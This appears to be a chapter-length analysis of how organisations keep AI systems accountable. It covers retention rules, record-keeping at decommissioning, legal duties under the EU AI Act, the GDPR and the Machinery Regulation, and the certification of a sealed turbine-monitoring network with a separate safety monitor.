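Governments often withdraw such systems. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2024) studied cancelled public systems in *Automating Public Services*, and according to Carnegie UK (2022) they identified 61 cancellations and pauses across Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 contested algorithms, 24 of which their owners had dropped. The paper calls the last phase "death", but people may still be seeking justice for past harm during it. In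 Arkansas, a program cut disabled people's home care, and nobody in the state could explain one recipient's cut even while the program was running. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public information, so their sample offers little evidence about systems that owners dropped quietly.

### From the decision to stop to the last deletion

ISO/IEC 5338 includes a disposal process, and an organisation that claims to follow the standard must justify and document any omission of it. The process takes up about one page of the standard, according to its contents list. ISO/IEC 8183 (2023) covers the life cycle of data and makes "data decommissioning" a separate stage before "system decommissioning". That order is risky if nobody has yet asked what an auditor might need.

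The US standards institute NIST gives fuller advice in its voluntary risk framework, which it is now revising. NIST's *Govern* warns that indiscriminate deletion can increase risk, because a retired system may matter in a later legal or security investigation. It recommends a policy on where and how long to store retired models, and on what else people would need to understand or run them, such as predictions and explanations. It leaves the retention period to the organisation. A companion item, which myctrl.tools reproduces, lists reasons to deactivate a system, including the end of its planned life and a risk that nobody can reduce in time.

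Frimpong proposes a protocol that starts by freezing the record of past decisions and goes on to review, repair, appeals and the assignment of responsibility. Nobody seems to have tested it yet. With NIST's advice, it suggests this sequence for the turbine:

1. The power station decides to retire the network and records who decided and why.
2. It suspends automatic deletion, exports the logs and saves the exact model file. This comes before the announcement, so that nobody can tidy up first.
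3. It notifies the manufacturer, the supplier and anyone whose systems use the score.
4. The three companies agree in writing who will answer questions, hold each record and pay for storage.
5. Engineers trace where the scores went. A maintenance database may still list a bearing as "suspect" because of a score from years earlier.
6. Each company deletes what it has no reason to keep, and records what it deleted, when and under which rule.

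The fifth step is easy to forget because the old scores no longer look like model output. Frimpong calls such remnants "data debris". The sixth step has a parallel in the audit catalogue *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, where Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask companies to document how they delete licensed data. Without that record, an auditor cannot tell whether a company deleted data lawfully or merely because it was convenient.

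### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

The EU's AI Act sets specific retention periods for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026.

| What | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, EU declaration of conformity | Provider | 10 years from the system's sale or first use |
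| Technical documentation, declaration, any certificate | EU representative of a provider from outside the EU | The same |
| Instructions for use, declaration, any certificate | Importer | The same |
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | A period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |

The ten years run from the start of the system's life. If a provider sells a system in 2028 and the customer retires it in 2043, the provider's duty to hold the documents for the authorities ends in 2038, five years before the system's last decision. Recital 71, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes, calls for up-to-date documentation throughout a system's lifetime. But recitals are not binding, and this one sets no period after retirement.

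*Article 12*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires that a system be able to log events throughout its lifetime, but nobody has to keep the entries that long. The Act requires companies to keep logs for an "appropriate" period of at least six months, but does not say when the six months begin. If they run from each entry, a company that keeps only the minimum will have just the last six months of logs at shutdown. Six months would be hard to defend as "appropriate" for a lender whose customers can sue for years, but the Act leaves that to be decided case by case.

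### What documents can prove without the logs

Ku and Siddiqui (2026) write in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* that a later review can examine the record of a decision, the system that made it, or how that system behaves on other inputs. They add that the AI Act's retention rules do not guarantee that the original model will still run. The table shows which questions an auditor could answer about the turbine's first stop.

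| Question | Documents only | With logs | With logs and a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the network pass its tests at a threshold of 0.5? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What were the readings and the score that night? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the crew inspect the bearing? | No | Yes, if the log has a field for it | The same |
| Does the network really give 0.53 on those readings? | No | No | Yes |
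| Would a normal temperature have prevented the stop? | No | Only if someone worked it out at the time | Yes |

Documents are most useful for finding faults that affect every decision. If they show that the training data contained no bearings of the turbine's type, an auditor can criticise the installation without the logs. A design document that listed dual nationality as a risk factor would show that the Dutch program took it into account, but a family would need its own record to find out whether that factor had changed its score. A company that keeps documents for ten years and logs for six months therefore remains answerable for its design long after it can no longer account for individual decisions.

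### When the law demands deletion

Keeping everything would break other laws. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and in many circumstances gives people the right to have their data erased. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

The GDPR's right to erasure only partly conflicts with keeping records, because it does not apply to data that an organisation needs to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a legal claim. Someone who needs the data for their own claim can ask the organisation to keep it but stop using it. These exceptions probably don't allow a lender to keep every applicant's file for 30 years in case somebody sues. The turbine's log is easier to deal with because the readings describe a bearing rather than a person. The station can replace the names of the operator and supervisor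 with codes and store the list linking codes to names separately.

In three settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered firms to destroy models as well as data.

| Firm | What the FTC alleged | What the firm had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Its photo app misled users about face recognition and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts | Those pictures, and face recognition models developed with users' photos |
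| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and any algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters | The images, and any models derived from them |

Such orders stop a firm from profiting from data it should not have had or used, but they can also destroy evidence. A Rite Aid customer whom staff wrongly confronted might want an expert to test how the software handled faces like hers, and the expert would need the software. FTC orders usually let a firm keep material that a law or a pending lawsuit requires, but that exception is little help to someone who has not yet sued.

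A court or regulator could instead take one sealed copy for testing and set a date for destroying it. This seems right for Rite Aid, where the dispute was about how the system treated people. It is less suitable for Kurbo, where the wrong was holding children's data at all. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so keeping a sealed copy might prolong that wrong.

Destruction orders also affect only the copies a firm controls. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that developers who publish their weights, or lose them in a leak, cannot in practice shut down the systems others build with them. These outside copies can help an auditor, who can still find one years later and compare its fingerprint with the one in the log.

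### Keeping proof without keeping the data

A hash chain of the kind described earlier has a weakness here. If the power station erases an entry, nobody can recalculate that entry's fingerprint, so one link in the chain can no longer be checked. The station can avoid this by giving each entry its own commitment and chaining the commitments:

cᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ rᵢ), hᵢ = H(cᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

H and eᵢ are as before, rᵢ is a random number, cᵢ is the commitment and hᵢ is the link in the chain. To erase the entry, the station deletes eᵢ and rᵢ but keeps cᵢ. An auditor can still verify the whole chain and see that an entry once existed. If the commitment did not include a random number, anyone could hash a guess such as "bearing not inspected" and see whether the result matched cᵢ.

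This method is also useful when decisions concern people. Suppose a lender gives each applicant a copy of the log entry and its random number on the day of the decision. The lender can later erase its own copy, and the applicant can still prove that hers is genuine as long as somebody has kept the commitments. Lawyers may disagree about whether a leftover commitment counts as personal data, but it cannot be used to restore an entry that everybody has deleted.

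A sealed archive keeps the content too. The station could encrypt the model and logs and split the key between the manufacturer and the certifier, so that neither could open the archive alone. Storage would cost almost nothing for a network the size of the turbine's. Making sure that someone can still run the model in 20 years is harder, so the custodian should replay some old decisions on receiving the archive and repeat the test from time to time. Encrypted personal data are still subject to the limits on how long a company may keep them.

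A firm can delete personal data and still keep a record that contains none. The AI Act requires this in its regulatory sandboxes, where firms develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. Under certain conditions, a firm may reuse personal data there that was collected for another purpose. It must delete the data when it leaves the sandbox or when the data's retention period ends, but it must keep a complete description of the training and testing, with the results. An auditor could use this description to judge the system as a whole, but not to tell whether it had treated a particular person wrongly.

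None of these methods helps people who don't know that the system existed. NIST suggests that organisations list retired models in their inventories alongside active ones for a set time. Public registers can also list retired systems. The EU's database of high-risk systems has a status for those no longer on the market or in service, and the Dutch government's algorithm register can mark an algorithm as out of use. These status fields allow an entry to remain after its system is retired, but they don't prove that agencies keep old entries. GovLoop's *The Missing Conversation* notes that US federal agencies must maintain inventories of their AI uses, but the memorandums that require these inventories only imply procedures for retiring a system.

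### When the supplier disappears first

A supplier can also end a service while its customers are still using it. Ku and Siddiqui report 22 retirements of commercial models by three providers, with a median life of about 16 months. A provider that built a high-risk system on such a model might have to keep the documents for more than eight years after the model was retired. The retirement date can also depend on who sells the model. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services in February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later date.

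The recommended replacement's answers are poor evidence of what the old model would have decided. Ku and Siddiqui compared answers from Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, the replacement recommended by the hosting company Groq, on 50 cases that called for approval or refusal. The models disagreed on 19 cases, and in 18 of those Llama approved and GPT-OSS declined. The sample is small, and the models ran with different settings, which may explain part of the gap. Random variation probably explains little of it, since repeating a question to the same model rarely changed the decision. But repetition often changed the wording of the reasons, so a company that wants a record of the reasons a model gave must save them when the model gives them.

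Some developers keep old models themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This promise protects against careless deletion, but it gives outside auditors no right to run the models and offers no protection if the company fails.

The AI Act requires each member state to decide how a provider's documents will stay available to the authorities for the rest of the ten years if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. Importers and EU representatives also hold copies, which provide some backup. If a deployer discovers a serious incident and cannot reach the provider, the duty to report it passes to the deployer. But the bankruptcy rule covers only documents. The logs and weights may sit on rented servers that nobody is paying for, or a liquidator may sell them.

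The turbine's owner can prepare for this only while the supplier is in business. The usual arrangement is escrow, in which an independent custodian holds a copy of the network and releases it to the owner if the supplier fails or ends the service. The deposit should include every version that has controlled the turbine, along with the code that prepares the readings. The contract should also give the owner a lasting right to run the network for investigations, because a copy is of little use if the licence ends with the supplier.

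## Can a manufacturer account for a component it cannot open?

An escrow copy lets the turbine's owner run the network but doesn't make it easier to interpret. The manufacturer faces this problem much earlier, when it sells a turbine that contains another company's model. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), treats whoever markets a machine under its own name as the manufacturer, even if others designed or built it. A certifier's questions about the network therefore go to a company that didn't train it.

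Several other companies may have supplied parts of the system that connects the bearing to the stop. One makes the vibration sensor, another makes the converter that turns the sensor's voltage into numbers, and the network's supplier may have started from a model it bought elsewhere. Faults can arise from how the parts fit together, even when each part works. If the network is designed for 10,000 values a second and the converter delivers 5,000, every vibration appears to have twice its real frequency.

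Secrecy in industry can also be hard to negotiate away, because the supplier's recordings may come from other power stations under contracts that forbid sharing them. A willing supplier could still give the manufacturer a count of recorded failures by type of bearing, speed and make of sensor.

Failures are rare and machines last for decades. Showing that the network misses fewer than about 1% of failing bearings takes 300 detections without a miss. If each of 100 turbines has a failing bearing once in ten years, the fleet would need 30 years to produce that many cases. The supplier would have retrained the network many times by then.

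### Thirty-six interviews about industrial AI

Decker and colleagues, all at Siemens, drew on 36 interviews to record how people in industry saw these problems in 2023. Their table lists 19 interviews with people in industrial automation and the rest with people from startups, vehicle projects, research institutes and technical associations. Only two interviewees were certification engineers. The paper rarely reports how many people held a view, so it is better evidence of the range of opinion than of what most of industry thought.

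The interviewees disagreed about what a certifier needs. Some favoured tests on data that only the certification authority would hold, and thought certifiers needed to understand only a model's function, its performance and the statistics. Others expected authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth, which a company that bought a sealed network could hardly claim to do.

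Hidden data would stop a supplier from tuning its network to the test, at least the first time, but a supplier that failed and resubmitted several times would gradually learn what the test contained. The authority would also have to find recordings of failing bearings that the supplier had never seen, and few exist.

Safety engineers had another difficulty because their arguments usually rest on causes, while a trained model relies on correlations. Interviewees thought explanation methods could help find errors and support a safety audit, but could not establish a safety claim on their own. They also reported that safety engineers did not yet know these methods.

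Many interviewees named the amount of computation as an obstacle to using explanations in a running system. Decker and colleagues add that exact Shapley values can be intractable even for logistic regression. The computation hardly matters for a turbine that seldom stops, but it would matter if the manufacturer wanted to monitor the explanations continuously for drift in the network. If LIME used 5,000 altered copies per explanation, a network that scores the bearing once a second would have to run 5,000 times a second.

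The interviewees also wanted explanations in the vocabulary of the engineer who receives them. A network may learn from a raw vibration signal, but a heatmap over thousands of values means nothing to a bearing specialist, who thinks in frequencies. A crack in the fixed outer ring of a simple ball bearing produces a knock each time a ball passes it, at a frequency of:

f = (n / 2) · r · (1 − d / D)

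Here n is the number of balls, r is the shaft's revolutions per second, d is the diameter of a ball, and D is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. With nine balls, 50 revolutions a second and d/D of 0.2, the frequency is 180 Hz. The engineer can compare the explanation "The score rose because vibration at 180 Hz rose" with the bearing's drawing. Somebody still has to check that the explanation is faithful to the network, for example by removing the 180 Hz component from the recording and running the network again.

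Interviewees disagreed about who should look after a model once it was running. Some suggested automation engineers, service technicians, operators or a new profession, while others thought only AI specialists could do the job. They also disagreed about whether to monitor the model, the data, or only a business figure such as throughput. At the power station, too many false stops would show up as lost output, but a failing bearing with a low score would not affect output until it broke.

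Data scientists tended to dislike taking responsibility for the models they had built because they found them hard to test. If the turbine contract doesn't say who is responsible for the model, the technician on site may be left with one that only the supplier's staff understand.

### Requirements on paper

Practice has become more formal since then, at least in some companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of field research, cites German practitioners who described formal requirements for explainability, shaped by regulation, customers, risk management and internal ethics policies. But the review also notes that practitioners may misread or mistrust explanations, and cites a field study in which poor records of how a team had chosen its inputs and measures made the model's outputs hard to explain.

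Much of this evidence is what people say about their work. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), an interview study in regulated industries, acknowledges that it did not observe its participants at work. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) instead has practitioners with at least two years of experience in AI projects think aloud while they work out, write down and check explainability requirements for a real Daimler Truck feature that monitors the side of the vehicle. The researchers plan to build a method from the results and try it on practitioners. The need for such a method suggests that a large manufacturer in 2026 may still lack a settled way to specify the explanation it wants from a component.

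### Documents, audits and tests at the boundary

A manufacturer that cannot open the network can still collect evidence about it, starting with the purchase contract. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, is a useful template for the clauses. It lists what the original provider of an AI system must give a company that turns it into a high-risk system, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. The turbine manufacturer could copy these items into its contract and add a right to inspect the training records at the supplier's office. If the supplier refuses access to the weights, a zero-knowledge proof could at least show which network produced a score.

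To test the component from the outside, engineers need nothing from its supplier except a working copy. They can replay recordings of healthy and failing bearings on a bench and compare the scores with what the inspections found. They should feed the signal in at the sensor cable so that the test also covers the converter. A recording with a strong 180 Hz signal would then expose the mismatch in sampling rates. They can also write down what the network should do when a sensor is disconnected, its reading freezes or its signal is delayed, and then test each case.

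If the network took just two readings, the manufacturer could test every combination in small steps on a bench. Testing vibration from 0 to 20 mm/s in steps of 0.1 and temperature from 0 to 150 °C in steps of 1 would take 30,351 runs. This would give the manufacturer a nearly complete record of the component's outputs without opening it, but would not show whether the scores were right about bearings. No such record is possible when the input is a raw signal of thousands of values a second. Decker and colleagues' interviewees described the lack of realistic test environments as a major problem.

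The table shows what these measures, and the monitor described below, could establish at the turbine. The figures are invented.

| Measure | What the manufacturer can prove | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's documents | The supplier declared 60 failures in its training data, 12 of them on this type of bearing | Whether that is true, and what the network learned from them |
| Audit at the supplier's office | The 60 recordings exist, and the delivered file is the one that passed the tests | Faults that neither company thought to look for |
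| Tests at the boundary | The installed network gives acceptable scores, in time, on a known list of signals | Its response to other signals |
| Separate monitor | The turbine stops if vibration stays above 9 mm/s, whatever the network does | Why the network stopped it at 6.8 mm/s |

The Machinery Regulation gives boundary tests some legal support. It requires that users be able to test a machine's safety functions where applicable, and that the manufacturer supply the special equipment and describe the procedure. The power station could therefore repeat part of the bench test every year, which would also check for unannounced changes to the network.

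### A monitor simple enough to verify

Engineers often protect people from a complicated controller by adding a simple one. This practice is part of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working when it is needed. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, ordinary safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI used to develop safety functions. A monitor for the turbine would be an example of the second.

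Suppose the manufacturer fits a second vibration sensor and wires it to a small separate controller. The controller's program has one rule: if vibration stays above 9 mm/s for two seconds, stop the turbine. An engineer can read the program in a minute and test it at every setting. No connection allows the network to switch the controller off.

Let m_N be the share of dangerous failures that the network misses, and m_M the share that the monitor misses. Then:

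share missed by both ≤ min(m_N, m_M)

If the manufacturer can show that the monitor misses 1% of dangerous failures, the monitor and the network together miss at most 1%, whatever the network computes. A certifier could accept that argument without an explanation of any score.

Multiplying the network's miss rate by the monitor's gives the share of failures that both miss only if their misses are unrelated. A crack that barely shakes the bearing, for example, may escape both. If the network misses 5% of failures and the monitor 1%, multiplying gives 0.05%. But if half of the failures that the monitor misses are also invisible to the network, the pair misses at least 0.5%, ten times as many.

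To justify the lower figure, the manufacturer would have to show that the two miss failures for different reasons, or test them together on many failing bearings. The first requires some knowledge of what the network reacts to, and hardly anyone has recorded the failures needed for the second. So the manufacturer can certify the turbine with an unexplained network as long as it doesn't count the network as contributing to safety.

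The monitor cannot reduce false stops and may add to them, because either device can stop the turbine. Letting the monitor overrule the network when vibration looks harmless would suppress the early warnings that are the reason for buying the network. The Machinery Regulation also forbids a design that prevents a machine from stopping once it has received the command. The monitor should therefore be able to stop the turbine but not to block a stop.

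Another type of monitor checks the network's inputs. If the speed or temperature leaves the range in the training data, the monitor alerts the crew not to rely on the score and switches to a lower fixed limit. This would work for a new range of speeds, but it could miss an unusual combination of individually normal readings, such as a hot bearing with hardly any vibration.

### What a machine must record

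The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks in Europe. The European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives 14 January, but it predates a published correction to the regulation's dates. The regulation's main duties on records of software and decisions follow.

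| What the machine must do | Which machines | For how long | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely | All with such software | At all times | No restriction stated |
| Collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to it | All with such software | No period stated | No restriction stated |
| Keep a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale or first use | All with such software | Five years after the upload | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
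| Record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems | Those with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying autonomy | One year after collection | National authorities, on a reasoned request |

The last duty is the most useful for explaining a stop, but it may not cover the turbine. The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning in use clearly qualifies. A supplier could argue that one with fixed weights does not, because nothing in it evolves after delivery. An authority could reply that the network's behaviour still came from machine learning, not from a programmer. On the supplier's reading, the log would have to show that version 3.3 replaced version 3.2, but not that version 3.2 gave a score of 0.80.

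The European Parliament explains that the same condition, fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, makes third-party assessment compulsory for safety components that use machine learning. A manufacturer that describes its network as fixed might therefore avoid both the decision record and this ground for an outside assessment.

Even where the duties apply, the retention periods are short for a machine that runs for 30 years. A log of a version uploaded in 2028 need not be kept beyond 2033. The regulation also requires the five-year and one-year records "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to an authority, so it gives the power station no right to see them. The manufacturer would do better to promise the station its own log in the contract.

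The regulation comes closest to requiring an explanation in its rules on ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". Taken literally, this would require the turbine to announce the stop and give the reason. But if the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer only has to come as close as it can, and a manufacturer with a black box would probably rely on that provision.

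### Machinery leaves the AI Act's direct rules

The AI Act would have added fuller duties for AI safety components in machines, but in July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to another part of the Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's articles now apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on technical documentation, logging, instructions for use, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

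In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to the move. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. No record allows the driver or a safety representative to find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. They fear that the replacement rules will come late or be weaker, and point out that standards can't create a protection that the law lacks.

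EUROGIP replies, in effect, that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them, but concedes that much depends on what the Commission writes. The start date is a weak ground for complaint because the AI Act's high-risk duties for other regulated products also begin on 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani also overstate their case when they write that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, because the one-year record of decisions is at least a partial one. But the forklift driver could not demand that record either, because only an authority can.

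The more serious loss for a manufacturer with a sealed component is Article 25. Its fourth paragraph requires the supplier of a component and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amendment also made breaches punishable by fines. But Article 25 is not among the articles that still apply to machinery, and the Commission does not have to reflect it in the new rules. From August 2028, a maker of high-risk medical devices can invoke this duty if its AI supplier refuses to cooperate, while the turbine manufacturer will have only its bargaining power unless the Commission does more than its instructions require.

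The definition of a safety component may give suppliers another way to avoid the requirements. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier might market the network as a maintenance aid and argue that the separate monitor would protect people if the network failed. But the definition also covers components intended to reduce risks to property, so this argument might not succeed for a network meant to stop a turbine from wrecking itself.

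### Factory guidance and aviation rules

Manufacturers do not yet have a finished set of binding rules for AI in either functional-safety guidance or aviation law. The certification company Nemko describes TR 5469 as guidance without mandatory requirements. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for its successor, TS 22440, which has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Voting and comments on the draft examples part closed in April 2026.

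The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further on explanations. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. It says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and extended its technical guidance in June 2026. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA will link the specifications to existing aviation rules through a second proposal.

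TR 5469 classifies AI starting with its relation to the safety function, while EASA starts with how much the AI does without a person.

| EASA level | What the AI does | A turbine equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorts old vibration recordings |
| 1 | Assists a person | Shows a score to the operator |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Stops the turbine while an operator supervises |
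| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Stops and restarts an unstaffed turbine |

The amount of evidence EASA wants also depends on safety impact. At level 1 the operator needs an explanation before acting, but at level 3 there may be nobody to read one at the time, so it would mainly serve maintenance staff, investigators and the authority. A manufacturer that follows TR 5469 could satisfy a certifier by building a strong safety function around the network and still have to explain the network's limits to an aviation-style regulator.

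EASA leaves room for unexplained parts. It suggests that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification, its term for formal acceptance of a tool, if somebody fully and independently verifies the outputs. For the turbine, alarms are easier to verify than low scores. The crew can check an alarm by opening the bearing after each stop. A low score means that the network has judged the bearing sound, so to verify it the crew would have to open the bearing when nothing seems wrong, and a power station that inspected every bearing that often would have little need for the network.

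### Where certifying around the network fails

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose certifying a model only if both its predictions and its explanations pass. Across several datasets and types of model, they found failures that the usual checks on predictions did not reveal. Those checks cover accuracy, calibration (whether events given a risk of 0.5 happen half the time) and conformal coverage (whether a model's stated range of answers contains the right one as often as promised).

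This is a good reason not to rely on the network's test results alone, but it does not defeat the argument for the monitor, whose 1% figure holds even if the network's predictions are worthless. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that certifying a system by performance alone leaves people with a limited understanding of how it fails and who is liable. That objection does apply to the monitor, which can save the turbine and still leave the supplier, the manufacturer and the power station arguing about who should pay for a false stop.

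The argument also depends on the monitor always being able to bring the system to a safe state. It can usually stop a turbine on the ground, but it cannot simply shut down an aircraft's engines in flight, so the aircraft's designers may need to know when to trust the AI and when to ignore it.

The manufacturer also needs a simple check that works. A forklift could carry a scanner that brakes for any object within two metres, which would protect people without recognising them. But it would also brake for boxes, so a warehouse might soon demand that someone weaken it. Similarly, Uber's engineers had made their test car wait before emergency braking because they feared false alarms.

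Speed may be the hardest constraint at the turbine. If some bearings go from 7 mm/s to destruction in one second, a monitor that waits two seconds acts too late. Lowering its vibration limit or shortening its delay would bring back the false stops that the network was supposed to avoid. If the network alone can give warning in time, it becomes the safety function rather than an extra. The manufacturer then has to justify the network with evidence about the network itself, and any gap in that evidence weakens the justification.

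People can also invalidate the safety argument without changing either device. After five years of good warnings, the power station may decide to inspect its bearings every two years instead of every six months. The monitor's 1% was measured on bearings that engineers inspected twice a year and replaced at the first sign of wear. With fewer inspections, more cracks may grow in ways that the monitor cannot detect, and the station would depend on a network that the manufacturer did not rely on in its safety argument. The safety case should therefore state the inspection interval, and changing that interval should require the same approval as changing the threshold.
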